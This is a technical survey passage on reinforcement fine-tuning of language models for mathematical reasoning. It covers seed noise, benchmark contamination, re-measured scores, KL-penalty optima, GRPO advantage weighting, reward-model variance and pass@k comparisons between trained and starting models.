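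Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary. They ran nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. On AIME 2024, the same model's scores differed by up to 15 points between seeds. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's average varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a benchmark of this size.

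More test runs do not remove the noise from training, because a second training run with a different seed produces a different model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the standard deviation between such runs at about 5 points in its own experiments. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 training runs for each method being compared, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Runs varied less in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which reports that three nearly identical runs with an 8-billion-parameter agent agreed to within about 2 points, compared with a gain of about 5 points from reinforcement fine-tuning.

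Noise is most misleading when researchers count the individual problems that a model has gained or lost. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained model twice on 200 problems, each time taking the most probable token at every step. Between the two runs, the model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of these changes came from the way the server groups requests into batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Larger samples did not remove the noise entirely. The same model failed 25 AIME problems on all 128 attempts at each, then solved seven of them once each in another 128 attempts. Without an untrained control, researchers could have reported those seven as new abilities.

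### Re-measured scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested released models under the same set-up, with ten seeds for each AIME exam and settings tuned for each model. Some of the results appear below, with each starting model listed above the versions that other groups trained from it. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and Minerva is another set of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
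|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% | 30.5% |
| → Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% | 28.6% |
| → DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| → LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% | 34.9% |
| → Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 25.7% |
| → Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% | 31.6% |

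The re-test almost exactly matched DeepSeek's own figure for its distilled model, 28.9% on AIME 2024. Further training of that model mostly achieved little. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but the re-test gave 29.7%, one point above the starting model. DeepScaleR was the exception, with gains of about 8 points on both AIME contests. Based on the spread between seeds, prediction noise gives those differences a standard error of only 2 to 3 points.

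Projects that started from purely pretrained models saw larger gains. Their MATH-500 scores rose by 12 to 19 points, and the Minerva scores of both models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B doubled. Perhaps these models had more room to improve, since the distilled model had already learned from R1's answers.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the exercise with 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, in line with the earlier re-test. Several other published scores also proved too high: DeepScaleR fell from 43.1% to 38.5%, and Polaris-7B from 72.6% to 66.5%. Those of two larger models, DAPO-Qwen-32B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, reproduced to within 2 points. Their developers had already averaged over 32 and 64 answers per problem. (Averaging is no guarantee, since Polaris's developers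 had also used 32.)

Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that reinforcement fine-tuning overfits to familiar benchmarks and that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better, but their results allow a less pessimistic conclusion. The supervised models they tested learned from the written reasoning of larger models, so the comparison largely repeats DeepSeek's finding that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own answers. Their evidence for overfitting is that LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025, with a similar pattern for Oat-Zero. The difference is striking, but another possible explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the starting model's pretraining data.

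### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for such leaks by giving models only the beginning of a problem. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then answered it correctly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question. The opening words give no hint of 2²⁴, so memorization is the only plausible explanation for Qwen's completion.

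The table gives the share of problems whose missing text each model reproduced exactly after seeing the first 60% or 40%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 39.2% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
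| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen model, it answered 2% correctly. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer and larger Qwen models. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58% of MATH-500 problems and no AIME 2025 problems. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama in completing the text of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, so a general skill at guessing how questions end does not explain their MATH-500 results.

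Leaked test problems make a gain hard to interpret, because training may teach the model to reason through a problem or merely to retrieve a solution it has already stored. A leak doesn't automatically create a false gain, since the starting model has seen the same problems. Checking whether a model can recite the problems can also miss leaks, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or translation that it cannot recite.

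To get around this, Wu and colleagues generated new problems. Their RandomCalculation benchmark consists of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built at random from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. An exact match is nearly impossible because many answers have long decimals, so the reward gives partial credit. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b it is

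r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 6490.42, an answer of 6490 earns 0.79 and an answer of 6480 about 0.5.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards, which had raised the same model's MATH-500 score, gave no reliable improvement on these problems. Llama also improved with correct rewards but did not exceed its starting model's best of 16. Reinforcement fine-tuning can therefore improve a model on problems it has never seen, at least when the test and training problems come from the same generator. Since the reward is higher for closer answers, part of the improvement may come from more accurate decimals rather than better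 handling of long expressions.

### Weak baselines and answer formats

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers. Most reported much lower starting scores than Alibaba or independent testers had measured for the same models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. A better prompt, a suitable temperature or a few worked examples would have raised scores as much without training.

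One of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training and gained 28.8 points after training with correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 64.3%, which would leave a gain of about 13 points. A reader of the post's LessWrong version objected that a better testing procedure might raise both scores equally, leaving the original gain intact. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out, because they knew of no released copies of the trained models to re-test. In the table above, LIMR and Oat-Zero beat the same starting model by 12 and 15 points when all three were tested the same way, so roughly half of the 28.8-point gain looks real.

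Even that may overstate the gain. A pretrained model has not been trained on the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and Wu and colleagues found that adding it sharply lowered the Qwen models' scores on MATH-500. Training teaches the model to handle the template. In their experiments, it mostly returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score the untrained model had reached without the template. How much of this model's MATH-500 gain remains therefore depends on which starting score one uses. MATH-500 is also the benchmark it has memorized most thoroughly.

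Gains on newer problems are easier to defend. Open-Reasoner-Zero went from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025, a contest held after its starting model was released. Formatting problems probably lowered its starting score, but it also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scored 7.3%. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that also predates the contest, ended 13.5 points above Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepScaleR gained 8 points starting from a model that could already format its answers. R1-Zero's 39-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 on AIME 2024 is too large to be noise, although leaked problems might account for some of it.

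### Transfer to other tasks

The gains that held up were all on mathematics problems, usually after training on mathematics. To see how far such training carries over, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on six other sets of mathematics problems. Scores rose in 58 of 72 comparisons. When they used the same procedure to train on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scores on other multiple-choice tests rose in only 28 of 72 comparisons. These counts overstate the amount of evidence because each training run is counted many times.

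Most of the mathematical gains were modest. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 70.8% to 75.7% on MATH-500 and from 1.3% to 6.2% on AIME 2026, while the other two models solved almost no AIME 2026 problems before or after training. After training on ARC-Challenge, one 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on other science questions at pass@1, from 40.1% to 41.6%, but fell from 68.8% to 63.6% at pass@5. That fall may mean little, because with four options per question, random guessing gets at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time. A model that stops varying its guesses therefore scores lower at pass@5 even if it has lost no knowledge.

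Gains in larger models also depend on the training subject. Tu and colleagues cite a comparison by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) in which models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other fields. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables only when trained on those tasks, which pretraining covers less well.

Training for reasoning mainly makes models attempt more factual questions. Tu and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 63 for a reasoning version trained with reinforcement learning and 76 for a distilled version. Accuracy stayed at about 17% on questions that all the compared models attempted. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would still show a gain, because the reasoning models attempted more questions. DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored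 34.6% on shared questions, up from V3's 27.5%, but its training also included supervised stages. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) warns more generally that high benchmark scores can hide brittle, over-specialized behavior, and calls for tests on altered problems.

### Consistency under rewording

Jiang and Zhai (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their problems describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. To reword a problem, they turn some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffle them all again, which leaves the answer unchanged.

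They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on other relations, such as taller and shorter, and kept "in front of" and "behind" for testing. The table shows the starting model and two training runs with different seeds:

| Measure | Starting model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 55.6% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| Accuracy, reworded | 53.3% | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Same answer when the prompt is repeated | 64.8% | 93.7% | 89.2% |
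| Same answer when the prompt is reworded | 57.3% | 73.3% | 67.3% |

Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on words left out of training. This is real transfer, but only between closely related tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on related data reached 100% on the relations it covered and barely changed the score on the others, though it used different data and a different budget from GRPO. GRPO achieved its result with very little learning signal. In the first run, only 28 of 600 updates had a nonzero advantage, because the four answers in each group were usually the same.

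Repeating a prompt shows how random a model's answers are, and rewording it also shows how much they depend on phrasing. The gap between agreement on repeated prompts and agreement on reworded ones grew from 7.5 points before training to more than 20 afterward. Much of the starting model's inconsistency was randomness, which training removed. The trained model tends to give the same answer until someone rephrases the question, so repeating the same wording is a poor way to check its answer.

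Results were worst on long lines. Training used lines of 16 to 128 people. On lines of 256 or more, the first run's answers to the two wordings agreed less often than chance would predict. Success on shorter lines does not require a chain of reasoning, because each person in the question appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to tell which end of the line they are at.

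## Theoretical limits on what training can change

Benchmarks measure what training did to particular models. The training objective also has an exact solution, which researchers can use to calculate the best result training could achieve on a single question. Some have used this solution to argue that reinforcement fine-tuning only makes a model better at producing answers it could already give. The mathematics is correct, but it is too narrow to establish that conclusion.

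### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one question, training with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, here the starting model. Consider a policy π* that multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R(y)/β), then divides by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

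Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π*(y) ).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every correct answer gets the same factor, e^(1/β). A model that starts with success rate p ends with

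p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

At β = 0.2 the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and a 1% chance becomes 1.48/(0.99 + 1.48), or 60%. The last column below uses β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*. The comparison is only rough because *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward.

| Starting chance of a correct answer | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98% | Almost 100% |
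| 1% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 99.999% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this optimum cannot lower pass@k for any k. If a trained model does worse than its starting model over many attempts, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

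### Support and coverage

The last row of the table is the basis of the support argument. A policy's support is the set of answers to which it gives nonzero probability. An answer outside the support never appears in a rollout, so it never earns a reward. The first version of *The Invisible Leash* stated as a theorem that the trained model's support lies within the starting model's.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out almost nothing. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so every answer is in the support. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this and added a bound for answers that are very rare. But that bound contains the factor e^(1/β), and at β = 0.2 it exceeds 100% unless the policy has barely changed (a KL divergence below about 0.00002). In a later version of the paper, they dropped the support theorem, changed "May Not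 Escape" in the title to "May or May Not Escape", and noted that reweighting can bring rare solutions within practical reach.

A finite number of samples cannot show whether a correct answer is impossible for a model or only rare. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. At β = 0.2, reweighting alone would raise that rate to 5%. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore uses "effective" support to mean the solutions likely enough to appear within a feasible number of attempts.

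In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use a coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers y. It is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a high-reward one, and it never exceeds exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either check the reward of a sizable share of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with the coefficient, up to a limit set by β.

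The proof uses a problem in which one good answer is hidden among a huge number of others. An algorithm can search blindly through parameter settings until one makes the hidden answer likely, which takes exponentially long, or it can keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears. The limit is on computation rather than feedback, because an earlier algorithm that explores deliberately needs few reward checks even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

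For the one-in-a-million answer in the table, the coefficient is 148 at β = 0.2 and about a million at β = 0.04. The first figure is low only because the optimal policy under a strong penalty still rarely produces that answer. Under a weak penalty, the optimal policy produces it far more often, and reaching that policy takes about a million samples for that one question. DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts across all its questions.

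*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a similar result in practice. When a model produced no correct two-step programs in 512 attempts per task before training, GRPO yielded almost none. The theorem, however, describes a worst case, with one prompt, a simplified model comparable to a network in which only the last layer can change, and a hidden answer that gives no partial clues. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring token by token replaces the coefficient for whole answers with a much smaller one for single tokens. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. The chance of getting the whole solution right is one in ten billion, but if something can recognize a good step, each step takes only about ten tries.

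### Weaker penalties and shared parameters

Many recipes omit the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops it because a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable however far the policy moves. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a variant of PPO, sets it to zero to encourage exploration.

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. At exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that only ever produces a single solution. The starting model then limits training only through what it samples. Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that these methods cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

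Even with a penalty, the limit weakens if the reference model is replaced during training, as R1-Zero's was every 400 updates. Under the formula, each replacement lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) again. Three rounds at β = 0.2 would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to 77%, if training found the answer and reached the optimum in each round.

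A bigger gap in the argument is that it treats each question separately, as if the model stored its answers in a table. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question. If an update moves the parameters by a small step g for question A, the log-probability of an answer y to question B changes by about

g · ∇log π(y | B).

When this is positive for correct answers, practice on A raises the success rate on B before the model has ever solved B. This can raise the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the model can then learn from that problem directly.

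Liu and colleagues found transfer of this kind when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Its average accuracy on five harder benchmarks nearly doubled. Part of the gain was recovery of accuracy lost to the chat template, which had lowered the untrained model's average from 33% to 24%. They interpret the rest as stronger reasoning habits rather than new knowledge, which seems right given how easy the training questions were. The result still shows that a limit for one prompt does not carry over to a model trained on thousands of prompts.

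Shared parameters can also hurt performance when the same product is negative. This is one way a trained model can lose the ability to solve problems that the starting model could solve, which cannot happen at the single-question optimum.

### How GRPO weights questions

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards changes which questions affect training most. With a 0/1 reward and a large group, the mean reward is close to the success rate p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one gets about −√(p/(1 − p)).

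Let s₊ be the average of ∇log π over correct answers and s₋ the average over wrong ones. A share p of the answers is correct, so the average update is

p √((1 − p)/p) s₊ − (1 − p) √(p/(1 − p)) s₋ = √(p(1 − p)) (s₊ − s₋).

The slope of the success rate is p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋). GRPO's update is that slope divided by √(p(1 − p)), and 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO with large groups therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions rather than the average of p. Davis and Recht derive this result and also show that fine-tuning only on the model's correct answers maximizes something close to log p.

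All three goals are highest when p = 1, so on a single question they have the same optimum. They differ when the model's capacity is too limited to maximize p on every question at once. Raising p from 1% to 2% on one question counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another if the goal is p, about four times as much under GRPO, and 35 times as much under log p. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either of the other two goals to p.

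| Success rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update size without the division | Update size in GRPO | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | +3.00 | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 1% | +9.95 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 85% |

The update sizes are the factors in front of (s₊ − s₋). GRPO's updates, like the plain ones, are largest for questions that the model solves half the time, but they shrink less as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. When the success rate drops from 50% to 1%, the plain update shrinks 25-fold and GRPO's shrinks fivefold.

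### Groups without signal

These formulas assume large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact factor for a group of G answers with k correct: √(k(G − k))/G. It is zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

At p = 0.01 and 16 rollouts, the chance that every answer in a group is wrong is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. In most of the other groups, only one answer is correct, and its advantage is √15, or 3.87, compared with 9.95 in the table. Averaged over all groups, the update is about 37% of the large-group value. GRPO's extra weight on hard questions is therefore much smaller in practice than in theory.

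Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would have no signal. A question that the model solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to get 95% of the large-group update, while one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. This result favors larger groups for harder questions, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found on a fixed budget.

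DAPO discards groups without signal and samples more questions until the batch is full. This keeps those groups from diluting the update, but the computation used to generate them is still wasted. At a 1% success rate, getting one usable group of 16 takes about 108 rollouts on average.

### Length and difficulty biases

Liu and colleagues criticize both of GRPO's divisions. Dividing by an answer's length gives answers with the same advantage the same total weight, spread evenly over their tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, and the policy drifts toward them. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same effect and reports that a model fine-tuned on both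 correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one fine-tuned only on correct ones.

The remedy, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also divides each answer's loss by a constant instead of the answer's length. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

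Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may therefore have come from the objective rather than better reasoning, but probably not all of it, since answers also grew longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. The bias also appears in PPO implementations. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but all five open implementations that Liu and colleagues checked do.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. Dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. It is a bias if the goal is to maximize the average success rate, but the extra weight may also help. Bay and Yearick ran a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions and no language model, in which GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Khatri and colleagues trained real models and found that whether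 they divided by the standard deviation made little difference to the performance ceiling.

### Accurate rewards that barely vary

Learned reward models can also provide little training signal, even when they rank answers correctly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. A model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. But the policy gradient depends on the differences between scores, which are tiny in the first case.

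Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(variance of the reward)^(−1/3),

where the variance is over answers that the initial policy is likely to write. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly while one that misorders almost every pair teaches faster. The inaccurate model needs to get only a few comparisons right, if they involve a good answer that the policy can readily learn to prefer.

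The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. Experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and in some, training on a reward model with more varied scores worked better than training on the true reward. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model that gives varied scores to one policy's typical answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

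Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can give a reward with little variance. If the model solves a question with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a question it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. This enlarges small differences, along with any noise in a learned reward, but has no effect when every answer in the group has the same score.

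## Repeated-sampling tests of trained and starting models

To test whether reinforcement fine-tuning gives a model new abilities, researchers have the starting and trained models attempt the same problems up to hundreds of times. They then compare the models' pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves each 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

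| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

Training made the model nine times as accurate in a single attempt but left it unable to solve one of the two problems. Seeing both effects requires pass@1 for the gain and pass@64 for the loss.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained using GRPO or a close variant. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems with images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and most answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The largest k was 128 for sets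 such as MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for AIME 2024.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models scored higher with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, some trained models were nearly 30 points ahead at k = 1 but behind at large k. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

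The starting models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the starting model was likely to write the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which equals 1 if a model gives every token a probability of 100%. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the starting model's own answers, so by this measure they were ordinary outputs for the starting model. But an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely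 ones. In a 1,000-token answer, five tokens with a probability of 1% each, rather than 100%, raise the perplexity by only about 2% but make the whole answer ten billion times less likely.

The conclusion that training leaves a model within the limits of its starting model fits most of these curves. A more controlled experiment in the same paper was less one-sided. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

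| Updates | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 updates, pass@1 had more than doubled on both tests while pass@256 had barely changed. Runs with three other algorithms, including PPO, matched or slightly beat the starting model at k = 256 on both tests. The clear losses at k = 256 came later, when pass@1 was rising only slowly.

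Less varied answers explain part of the loss. Pass@k improved slightly when the trained model's temperature was raised until its entropy matched the starting model's, but the trained model still scored lower. With a small KL penalty, pass@1 was about the same as without it, and pass@128 was much lower.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on R1's written answers, scored well above its starting model at every k tested. The test can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, although the distilled model had the advantage of a much stronger teacher.

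### Guessed answers

Lucky guesses also raise scores more when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to be right by accident, which favors the starting model.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they dropped 12 problems that the starting model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for four of six. Guessing seems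 to have been uncommon on these problems, but the AIME sample is very small.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using a language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, they found that training helped at every k, so the starting model no longer caught up. This is good evidence that guesses inflate some of the mathematical curves. The stricter measure is less reliable at large k, because a judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning has hundreds of chances to do so. The finding also doesn't undermine the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

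### Problems gained and lost

A fall in pass@256 means only that a model lost more problems than it gained. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training does enable models to solve new problems, but that larger losses on other problems hide these gains.

Their explanation starts from how much pass@k improves when a problem's success rate p rises slightly. The slope is

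k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to a problem's success rate p is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. With eight rollouts per problem, training cannot observe a success rate between these two values. Once one of the eight rollouts is correct, the problem's pass@256 is probably already close to 100%. The true success rate may be well below 1/8, but even a rate of 2% gives a pass@256 of 99.4%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favors, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining.

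They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of olympiad problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems from those two sets and AIME 2025. The starting model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them. The trained model solved 70 of these after two epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved.

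Some of these changes are chance. If training had no effect on a problem, and the two tests together produced c correct answers, all of them would fall in the later test with probability

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

which is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Only three of the 38 final gains had five or more correct answers. Among the 152 losses, 32 were problems that the starting model had solved at least five times. The losses therefore have much stronger support than the gains.

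Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice, and on the second test it solved 28% of the AIME problems it had failed on the first. The 70 early gains are a similar share, 26%, of the problems that Chen and colleagues tracked. The models and numbers of attempts differ, but the comparison makes the early gains look especially doubtful, because resampling alone might account for most of them.

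Even when a gain is real, the starting model may not have lacked the ability entirely. If it fails a problem in all 256 attempts, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

A more direct test of the overtraining account is to change which problems the model trains on. Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, so they used a loss that gives every wrong answer a negative reward and makes it less likely. Their full method also includes problems with a few successes, at a lower weight. The table compares its pass@256 with that of a plain policy gradient trained on every problem:

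| Benchmark | Starting model | Plain policy gradient | Weighted toward unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

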